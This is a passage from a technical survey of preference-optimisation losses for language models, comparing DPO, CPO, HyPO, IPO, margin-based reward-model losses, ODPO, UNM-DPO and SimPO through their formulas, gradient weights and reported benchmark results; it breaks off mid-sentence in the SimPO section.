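Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that negative margins are a flaw in DPO. They show that its loss approaches a hinge as β grows:

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta}L_{\text{DPO}} = \max\left(0,\;\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta\right).$$

For the Canberra pair, with a gap of −5 under the reference model and −2 under the policy, this limit is zero. A hinge that required the policy to favour the preferred answer would still be 2. Developers use small values of β, often 0.1 or less, but the limit is still relevant because gaps between whole answers are large. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the reference gap had a standard deviation of about 47. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives about 4.7, and at that distance from zero the logistic loss is already close to a hinge.

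Yang and colleagues call the region where Δ<sub>ref</sub> < Δ<sub>θ</sub> < 0 the "undesirable solution space". For a pair in this region, the policy has improved on the reference model but still favours the rejected answer. No pair starts there, because the two gaps are equal at first. A pair with a reference gap of −47 enters straight away, and its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the policy gap reaches zero. Yang and colleagues describe policies as trapped in the region, but "slowed" would be more accurate, since the gradient never vanishes and always pushes the policy gap upwards. A short training run may still end before the policy gets out.

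One could reply that the KL penalty is supposed to do this, since developers add it to keep the policy near the reference model. The optimal policy gap is the reference gap plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference gap is −47 and the second term is 11, the optimum is −36. A policy with that gap still favours the rejected answer, but it makes the trade-off that the objective specifies. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's optimum can favour the rejected answer too. They object that DPO's loss curve does not reveal this, whereas a developer using RLHF can diagnose the problem and adjust β or the reward model.

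They also make a stronger claim, that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if RLHF's optimum favours the preferred answer in every pair. The proof does not support this. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that some raters choose the other answer, DPO's expected loss is lowest exactly at RLHF's optimum, whether that optimum is positive or negative. If every rater gives the same label, DPO pushes the gap towards infinity and so departs from any finite RLHF optimum, positive or negative, even for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

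How often the optimum is negative depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues find a negative optimum in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. Their average reward term is only 0.2, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. If that is a Bradley-Terry difference, raters would choose the better answer 50.5% of the time. If they chose it 75% of the time, the share of pairs with a negative optimum would fall only to about 37%, assuming that the reference gaps are roughly normally distributed.

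A negative gap can also be harmless. The Canberra gap is negative because the correct answer is longer, and a model can name Canberra in thousands of wordings. Each may be less probable than the two-token "Sydney." while all of them together are far more probable. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO's comparison as a prediction of which answer people prefer, based on how the policy has reweighted the two answers relative to the reference model. Under this interpretation, a gap that moves from −5 to −2 is a correct prediction. But users receive text from the policy alone, so Chen and colleagues consider the policy's own ranking more important in practice.

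### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which shares its abbreviation with the older Contrastive Preference Optimization. It adds γ times the average policy gap to the RLHF objective, so the policy earns something extra for favouring preferred answers outright. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so the condition for the optimum contains the reciprocal of each answer's probability under the optimal policy. Those probabilities are unknown, and Yang and colleagues substitute the reference model's:

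$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The added margin is enormous for whole answers. An answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a probability of e<sup>−100</sup>, whose reciprocal is about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup>. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.25, which barely reduces that number. No policy could reach a margin that large, so every pair would keep a weight of 1 throughout training. Huang and colleagues had found this kind of unlimited push unstable in speech recognition. The number is also too large for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

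The theory in the paper does not cover this case. The error bound for the substitution requires γ to be at most β/(2e) times the smallest reference probability in the data, and the rewards lower that limit further. Yang and colleagues call the condition mild. With β at 0.1, it would limit γ to 0.018 even if the reference model gave an answer a probability of 1, and for the 100-token answer the limit is below 10<sup>−45</sup>. In one appendix, they defend the huge margins as a stronger correction for hard pairs. In another, they replace the bracket with a constant and call the result the most practical form of the method. The proof that CPO guarantees a non-negative margin also uses a constant, 2γ. It lets β go to infinity but keeps the term 2γ/β, which vanishes in that limit unless γ grows as well.

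The experiments probably used a far smaller margin than the formula gives. Raising γ from 0.10 to 0.25 increased the length-controlled win rate from 26.5% to 34.0%, but under the formula as written, both settings would give every pair a weight of 1. If β was 0.1, a constant margin of 0.5 raised the required policy gap by 5. The target is then positive only for pairs whose reference gap is above −5, so most of the negative targets stay negative.

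The main results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both benchmarks use a language model to judge a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 21.5% | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
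| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is small. On Arena-Hard, its 90% confidence interval lies just above DPO's but overlaps with SimPO's.

The differences were much larger when the reference model was deliberately damaged. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. But the damaged model was also the starting point for training, so any loss that moves the policy further from its starting point might do better here, whether or not negative margins were the problem.

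### HyPO and the clipped reference

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose a simpler repair, called HyPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right]\right).$$

The target is now never negative, and pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep DPO's target. The table shows the weights for β = 0.1.

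| Reference gap | Policy gap | Weight under DPO | Weight under HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| −5 | −2 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| −47 | −47 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −47 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The change is modest for the Canberra pair but large for pairs whose reference gap is far below zero, where DPO's weight almost disappears while the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". A better reference model doesn't remove it. Even with a reference model trained by SimPO, about 45% of the pairs in their training data had a negative reference gap.

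In a run with identical settings for both methods, the policy itself ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO. HyPO's answers also won 56% of direct comparisons with DPO's. In the headline results, which started from the base version of Llama-3-8B, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3% for DPO, but that version of HyPO also used a SimPO-trained reference model and a constant extra margin of 10. Across four AlpacaEval scores, the full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, of which clipping alone accounts for 4.7. The constant margin added 1.5 points with the SimPO-trained reference model but only 0.1 without it.

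Yang and colleagues reach nearly the same loss by another route. Their second method, Conservative Explicitly Constrained Preference Optimization (E-CPOC), requires the policy gap of every pair to be at least some positive number *c*. After smoothing, the target for the policy gap becomes

$$\frac{1}{k}\log\left(e^{kc} + e^{k\Delta_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

where *k* controls the sharpness. For large *k* this is simply the larger of *c* and Δ<sub>ref</sub>. The formula is algebraically identical to the smoothed version of HyPO with a threshold of *c* instead of zero. It contains no reciprocals of probabilities, so it avoids CPO's difficulty with long answers.

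Yang and colleagues have not tested E-CPOC, so HyPO's results are the closest evidence for it. They tested DPO with the reference gap clipped at zero, which is HyPO without its additions. This clipped version had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. The comparison has no score for plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether clipping helped.

When a pair is mislabelled and the reference model favours the better answer, clipping makes HyPO push harder than DPO towards the worse one, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. HyPO also uses summed log-probabilities, so it gives extra weight to pairs whose gap is negative only because the preferred answer is longer. This may explain why, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points above DPO's but its length-controlled win rate was only 3.8 points above. The pattern did not appear in the other three settings.

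### IPO: a fixed distance from the reference

DPO, CPO and HyPO set different targets, but they share the logistic loss, which keeps falling however far the policy exceeds its target. Azar and colleagues warned that this is dangerous when preferences are nearly deterministic. The Bradley-Terry model converts a preference probability into a reward difference by taking its log-odds. A probability of 75% gives 1.1, 99% gives 4.6, 99.99% gives 9.2, and 100% gives infinity. At 100%, the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability for any finite β, so the KL penalty no longer works.

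Such cases may not be rare, because a training set can look deterministic even when people's preferences vary. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have only one label per pair. If 75% of people prefer an answer and the dataset records the choice of just one of them, that answer appears to be preferred 100% of the time.

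Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), keeps the KL penalty, with its weight now written τ, and changes the reward. An answer's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a random answer from the reference model. This number lies between 0 and 1, so two rewards can differ by at most 1, and the optimal policy gap can differ from the reference gap by at most 1/τ. IPO measures that difference with

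$$h_\pi(y_w, y_l, x) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},$$

which equals Δ<sub>θ</sub> − Δ<sub>ref</sub>, and trains it towards a fixed value:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h_\pi(y_w, y_l, x) - \frac{\tau^{-1}}{2}\right)^2.$$

The factor of one half comes from using each label in both directions. The label sets a target of 1/τ for *h* when read as "*y*<sub>w</sub> beats *y*<sub>l</sub>", and a target of 0 when read as "*y*<sub>l</sub> does not beat *y*<sub>w</sub>". The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when *h* is halfway between these targets, at 1/(2τ). Averaged over many labels, this gives the same optimum as regressing on the true difference in rewards, provided the answers in the pairs come from the reference model.

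With τ at 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one should rise by a factor of about 148 and then stop. Beyond that point, the loss grows again and its gradient pushes the odds back down. The logistic and hinge losses never do this.

Like DPO, IPO measures distance from the reference gap, so it does not remove negative margins. At zero loss, the Canberra pair would go from a gap of −5 to 0, a tie. A pair with a reference gap of −47 would end at −42, and the policy would still strongly favour the rejected answer.

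Hu and colleagues prove a related limit for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference model is ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under fairly mild assumptions, any loss in the family that improves the model on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones, because the loss applies the same regularisation to both. HyPO and E-CPOC fall outside the family because they treat a pair differently depending on the reference gap.

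Fixing the gap within each pair also leaves the policy free to give more probability to answers outside the pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three possible answers, where the preference data compare only two. IPO's loss determines the ratio between those two probabilities but not their sum, so a policy can minimise the loss while moving probability to the third answer. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of zero, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Language models give every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite for them, but it could still be very large.

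## Margins set by how much better the preferred answer is

IPO sets the same target distance from the reference model for every pair, however much better the preferred answer is. Annotators can often judge how much better it is, and some datasets record the strength of each preference. A loss can use that rating to set the target margin, so that the preferred answer must score much higher when it is clearly better but only slightly higher when the two answers are nearly tied.

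### Llama 2's reward models

Meta tried this on the reward models for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models it released in 2023. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, an option that also covered "unsure". Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin that depends on this rating, *r*, inside the logistic loss:

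$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - m(r)\bigr).$$

They compared two sets of margins with the plain loss. The table gives the margins and the ranking accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins, *m* | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins, *m* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
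| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy, large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, at most 1.6 points over the plain loss even on the clearest pairs, and the ablation has no error bars. Tripling the margins raised the result by 0.3 points on those pairs but lowered it by 0.7 on the near ties. Near ties have a margin of zero in both sets, so their loss function did not change. That drop probably happened because other pairs contributed a larger share of the gradient. At a score gap of 2, a "significantly better" pair has a gradient weight of 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, while a near tie stays at 0.12.

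Touvron and colleagues considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model, so this is a reasonable trade. But such pairs became scarcer because annotators compared answers from successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, and the share of near ties rose sharply as the answers improved.

Touvron and colleagues found that the margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which they called a "binary split pattern", and that larger margins made the split more pronounced. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution and recommended further work on calibrating rewards.

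Margins stretch the scores, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that three quarters of raters call one answer slightly better and the rest call the other slightly better. Without a margin, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.1, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the correct probability of 75%. If every label has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.8, which corresponds to 86%. Meta standardised the rewards before passing them to PPO, which corrects their overall spread but can't merge two clusters into one.

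According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing its benefit shrink with scale. The book also reports that most developers still reduce ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" rather than using the strength of preferences.

### Subtracting the strength or multiplying by it

The weak results could mean that strength ratings contain little useful information, or that subtraction is a poor way to use them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested an alternative at the chip company NVIDIA. Their annotators rated the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a strength *k* of 1, 2 or 3. With *g* for the score gap, the two losses are

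$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g - k), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -k\log\sigma(g).$$

The margin loss is Llama 2's, with the strength as the margin. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary logistic loss by the strength, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data. A pair's gradient weight is σ(*k* − *g*) under the margin loss and *k*σ(−*g*) under the scaled loss. For a "much better" pair, this gives:

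| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin loss, k = 3 | Scaled loss, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Subtracting a margin can't raise a pair's weight above 1, and the weight of a badly misordered pair is already close to 1. At a gap of −3, the margin loss gives a "slightly better" pair a weight of 0.98 and a "much better" pair a weight of 1.00, so it treats a small mistake and a serious one almost the same. The scaled loss gives the same pairs weights of 0.95 and 2.86.

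Multiplying the loss by the preference strength also doesn't change the gap that minimizes it when all raters report the same strength. If raters split three to one, for example, both the scaled loss and the plain loss are lowest at a gap of 1.1.

Wang and colleagues defend the scaled loss by comparing loss values instead of gradients. When the model gives a "much better" pair a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. But the pair's own gradient always widens the gap, so any harm would have to come from competition with other pairs.

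Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs, most of them judged by three to five annotators. They had dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear average preference. Some of the reward models started from the chat model, and others from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs.

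| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points. The rating model had scored 93.0 before any training on pairs, and only the scaled loss improved on that. Larger gradients overall are unlikely to explain the result, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each loss and their optimiser, AdamW, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. The relative weights of the pairs must have mattered more. However, the lead is only about a point, and they used RewardBench itself to choose which checkpoint to report. The plain and margin losses tied overall, but the margin loss was 4.1 points better on safety and 3.1 points worse on reasoning.

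The advantage largely disappeared when the same three losses were built into DPO. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% for the margin version and 41.0% for the scaled version, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. One reason may be that the margin and scaled versions worked best with a β of 0.001. With that β, the log-probability gap has to grow by 1,000 before the implicit rewards differ by 1. A pair's weight in the margin version therefore stays close to its starting value of σ(*k*), which is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 depending on the strength, so the margin acts as a mild multiplier.

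NVIDIA kept using the scaled loss for reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a larger dataset covering more tasks and languages, used it because of the earlier comparison.

Wang and colleagues also expected the scaled loss to cope better with labelling errors, because annotators more often mislabel pairs of similar quality. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked this premise on the HelpSteer3 data. They set aside one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which all the other annotators agreed on the winner. When the others reported weak preferences, the excluded vote agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When they reported stronger ones, it agreed in all 3,929 cases. Strength ratings therefore carry some information about how reliable a label is, but this doesn't establish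 that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", as both of NVIDIA's formulas assume.

### ODPO: an offset for DPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already brought strength-dependent margins to DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the difference between the two implicit rewards:

$$L_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - m\bigr), \qquad m = \alpha f(d).$$

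Here *d* is the difference between the two answers' quality scores, *f* is an increasing function, and α scales the margin. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. The scores can come from human ratings or an automatic scorer such as a classifier.

The offset adds to the margin DPO already takes from its reference model, so the gap between the policy's log-probabilities must exceed Δ<sub>ref</sub> + *m*/β. In the Canberra example, an offset of 1.8 with a β of 0.5 raises the target from −5 to −1.4. Even with a large offset, then, the policy can meet the target while still favouring the wrong answer.

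#### The motivation from noisy scores

Amini and colleagues derive the loss from a standard reading of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a rater perceives each answer's score with some random noise and picks whichever comes out higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values, the difference between two independent noise terms follows a logistic distribution. The preferred answer then comes out ahead with probability σ(*g*), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. It comes out ahead by more than *m* with probability

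$$P(\text{lead} > m) = \sigma(g - m).$$

ODPO maximises this second probability. It treats a strong preference as evidence that the rater perceived a lead of more than *m*.

This derivation explains the form of the loss, but it doesn't fully model how people give ratings. With a gap of 2 and an offset of 1, the preferred answer has a 73% chance of leading by more than 1, and the rejected answer has a 5% chance. In the remaining 22% of cases, neither leads by that much, and the loss has no label for this outcome. Khorasani and colleagues, who use a similar construction, note that a proper model would need boundaries between all the rating categories. The derivation also doesn't determine how large *m* should be for a given rating.

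#### What a logarithmic offset does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used α = 1 and the logarithm of the quality difference, so *m* = log *d*. This offset is negative whenever *d* is below 1. The pair's gradient weight becomes

$$\sigma(\log d - g) = \frac{d}{d + e^{g}}.$$

The scaled loss with a strength of *d* has a weight of *d*/(1 + e<sup>g</sup>), which is almost the same as the ODPO weight when the gap *g* is large. On pairs that the model already orders well, a logarithmic offset therefore works much like a multiplier. The two differ on badly misordered pairs because the ODPO weight cannot exceed 1.

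In the sentiment experiment, the offset's effect comes mostly from lowering the required margin for pairs with close scores. A classifier scored film reviews from 0 to 2, with negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two positive reviews differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. A positive and a negative review differ by 1 to 2, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.69. Under DPO, every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5. Under ODPO, a pair scoring 1.9 and 1.8 starts at 0.09, and a pair scoring 1.95 and 0.05 starts at 0.66.

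#### Sentiment, toxicity and summaries

For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They compared methods on the average reward of the generated text and on the KL divergence from the starting model, since a method can usually gain reward by moving further from that model. The table shows results for DPO and ODPO with β = 0.5, and for SLiC with a constant margin of 1.

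| Method | 5,000 pairs: reward (KL) | 7,500 pairs: reward (KL) | 10,000 pairs: reward (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 0.71 (0.55) | 0.81 (3.56) | 0.85 (209) |
| DPO | 0.72 (0.39) | 0.83 (4.13) | 0.86 (32.3) |
| ODPO | 0.76 (0.35) | 0.87 (3.09) | 0.89 (18.7) |

ODPO had a higher reward and a lower divergence than the other two methods at every dataset size. The result also held across 14 values of β. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of the runs that no other run beat on both measures used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did.

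One ablation replaced the logarithmic offset with the raw difference, which is always positive. This version also beat DPO, but it reached a reward of about 0.8 only at a divergence of around 1, while the logarithmic offset reached it at 0.4. In another ablation, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the reward but moved the model further from its starting point.

The toxicity experiment used the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 10,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, whose share of the best runs fell from 100% to 57%. Knowing how much better the preferred answer is seems to help most when pairs are scarce, perhaps because with more pairs the model can infer this from the comparisons themselves.

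In both of these tasks, the same classifier set the offsets and judged the results. The summarisation experiment is a harder test because it used human ratings. Annotators had scored summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between two scores. A one-point difference gives an offset of 0, which makes the loss the same as DPO's, and the maximum difference of six points gives 1.8. Amini and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4 compare the summaries for 100 posts. At five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the direct comparisons. The average is 53.6%, and with 100 posts per temperature, only the 62% is clearly better than chance.

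The ratings may have limited this result, because annotators scored each summary separately and such scores miss some differences. In NVIDIA's data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs and preference strengths derived from separate ratings. It scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 93.7 for a model trained on direct comparisons.

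### UNM-DPO: a scale for each prompt

ODPO assumes that preferences are equally noisy on every prompt. But a vague request can divide raters more than an arithmetic problem, even when the difference in quality is the same. The Gumbel model can account for this by multiplying the noise by a scale *q* that depends on the prompt. The probability of preferring *y*<sub>w</sub> is then σ(*g*/*q*), which gets closer to 50% as *q* increases.

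Khorasani and colleagues combine such a scale with a strength-dependent margin in a family of losses called uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO). The margin is τ*k*, where *k* is again the strength from 1 to 3 and τ is a coefficient, usually 1. They tried two orders of operation:

$$L_{\text{AO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{g}{q} - \tau k\right), \qquad L_{\text{WR}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{g - \tau k}{q}\right).$$

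The "advantage-only" version (AO) divides the gap by the scale, then subtracts the margin. The "whole-residual" version (WR) subtracts the margin first, then divides by the scale. The example pair is rated "better", so *k* = 2, and its implicit rewards currently differ by 3. The "target gap" columns show the gap at which the input to the sigmoid is zero.

| Prompt scale q | AO: sigmoid input | AO: target gap | WR: sigmoid input | WR: target gap |
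|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/0.5 − 2 = 4 | 1 | (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/2 − 2 = −0.5 | 4 | (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 | 2 |

AO measures the margin in units of noise. It requires a gap of 4 on the noisy prompt, so a gap of 3 is too small, but only 1 on the quiet prompt. WR measures the margin in units of reward and always requires a gap of 2. Its scale changes only how sharply the loss responds when the gap is too small. At a gap of 0, the pair's gradient weight under WR would be 1.96 on the quiet prompt and 0.37 on the noisy one.

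#### What the scale measures

The scale is hard to learn because most prompts in the data have only one pair of answers. A small difference in reward with little noise can imply the same preference probability as a large difference with a lot of noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that margins of known size can resolve this ambiguity, but only when a prompt has several comparisons whose margins can't all be written as differences between fixed scores, one per answer. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data meet this condition, excluding one record that compares an answer with itself.

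They therefore predict the scale from the prompt's text, in three steps:

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups, with a strength-dependent margin and no scale.
2. Each pilot computes the implicit reward gaps for the group it did not see.
3. A small network learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 that minimises the WR loss on these gaps. They then freeze it and train the final policy.

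The fitting step lowers the scale where a pilot's gap exceeded the margin and raises it where the gap fell short. The fitted scale therefore measures how well the pilots did on similar prompts. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect task difficulty or the pilots' errors as well as disagreement among annotators.

One of their earlier variants gives reason to doubt that noise is the important ingredient. It trained the network directly to predict how widely annotators' ratings varied, but on held-out prompts the predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual variation. A one-billion-parameter policy trained with these nearly uninformative scales still beat DPO on 56% of one set of 400 prompts and 54% of another set of 800.

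#### Results on HelpSteer3 and AlpacaEval

The strongest version, ULNM-DPO-WR, normalises each answer's log-probability ratio by length, both when fitting the scale and when training the policy. The table compares it with other methods on Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. The HelpSteer3 columns show win rates against a DPO-trained copy of the same model on 800 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The AlpacaEval column shows length-controlled win rates against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

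| Method | HelpSteer3, 1B | HelpSteer3, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50% (baseline) | 50% (baseline) | 16.4% |
| DPO with margin k | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| ODPO with margin 0.75k | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| UNM-DPO-AO | 56.9% | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| UNM-DPO-WR | 55.9% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| ULNM-DPO-WR with q fixed at 1 | not tested | 56.6% | 17.8% |
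| ULNM-DPO-WR | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the HelpSteer3 results extend about 3.5 points either way. The second and third rows use the same loss with different coefficients, because this version of ODPO has no logarithm. Their results suggest that adding a strength-dependent margin to DPO achieves little by itself. The 54.8% is the only gain clearly above chance, and the same policy did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval.

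Neither order of operations is consistently better. AO did better on the smaller model and WR on the larger one, but both differences are well within the uncertainty. The two runs on the larger model also differ in more than the order, because WR used scales from the one-billion-parameter pilots and AO used scales from the eight-billion-parameter pilots.

The learned scale has better support. When both policies used length normalisation and the strength-dependent margin, the one with learned scales won 57.7% of direct comparisons against the one with *q* fixed at 1 (interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Its answers were also slightly shorter than DPO's, so a judge's bias towards long answers can't explain its lead. However, the five pilots add considerably to the amount of training. Each policy also comes from a single training run, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, so they don't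 capture how much the results could change with a different random seed.

#### How large the margin should be

Khorasani and colleagues also varied the margin coefficient τ for UNM-DPO-WR, using the one-billion-parameter model, the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset and 224 test prompts. They kept the learned scales fixed.

| Margin coefficient τ | Win rate against DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 48.2% to 60.7% |
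| 1 | 60.3% | 54.0% to 66.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.2% | 47.5% to 60.5% |

The figures are highest at τ = 1, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the first two rows differ by 13 prompts. The learning rate and the length of training had effects at least as large. With τ at 1, changing them moved WR's win rate between 50.0% and 60.3%, and the table reports the highest of those six results. An earlier search on HelpSteer3, for a previous version of AO, also picked 1 from five candidates between 1/3 and 1.5. A τ of 1 is therefore a reasonable default for ratings on this three-point scale, though the experiments can't rule out that 0.5 or 1.5 would do just as well.

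## SimPO: one fixed margin for every pair

SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses the same target margin for every pair, whereas UNM-DPO needs a strength rating for each pair and five extra training runs to set its scales. SimPO also needs no reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed it as a replacement for DPO, and later papers routinely use it as a baseline.

### The loss

The loss for one pair is

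$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \gamma\bigr), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|},$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is the target margin. The score *s* is the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. RRHF had already ranked answers by the same average, but with a hinge loss, no margin and an added likelihood term. SimPO uses the logistic loss and has no likelihood term.

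In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty. SimPO has no such penalty, so its β only scales the scores. It has to be much larger than DPO's because SimPO averages over tokens instead of summing, which makes the scores of two responses differ far less. Meng and colleagues used values between 2 and 10 for SimPO and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

The SimPO paper describes the margin γ as ensuring a gap of at least γ between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, but a logistic loss only encourages that gap. A pair that exactly meets the target still has a gradient weight of 0.5.

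### Why SimPO drops the reference model

SimPO drops the reference model partly to save time and memory. On eight H100 GPUs, it took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. A DPO implementation that runs the reference model separately can match the memory saving, so that saving is not inherent to the loss.

The main reason is that DPO trains the ratio between two models' probabilities, but only one of those models writes the answers. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability. SimPO can't produce this disagreement because its score is the average log-probability.

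SimPO's reward only approximately matches how a model generates text, as the SimPO paper acknowledges. A model that samples its text picks one token at a time and never compares the average log-probabilities of two finished answers. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions, so a better ranking by probability does not guarantee better text.

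Without the reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. The KL divergence they measured stayed reasonably small, but they concede that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text.

### Two answers of unequal length

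In the Canberra example, the correct answer has 16 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and "Sydney." has 2 tokens with an average of −1.5. With β = 2, the scores are −1 and −3, so the gap is 2. The gradient is

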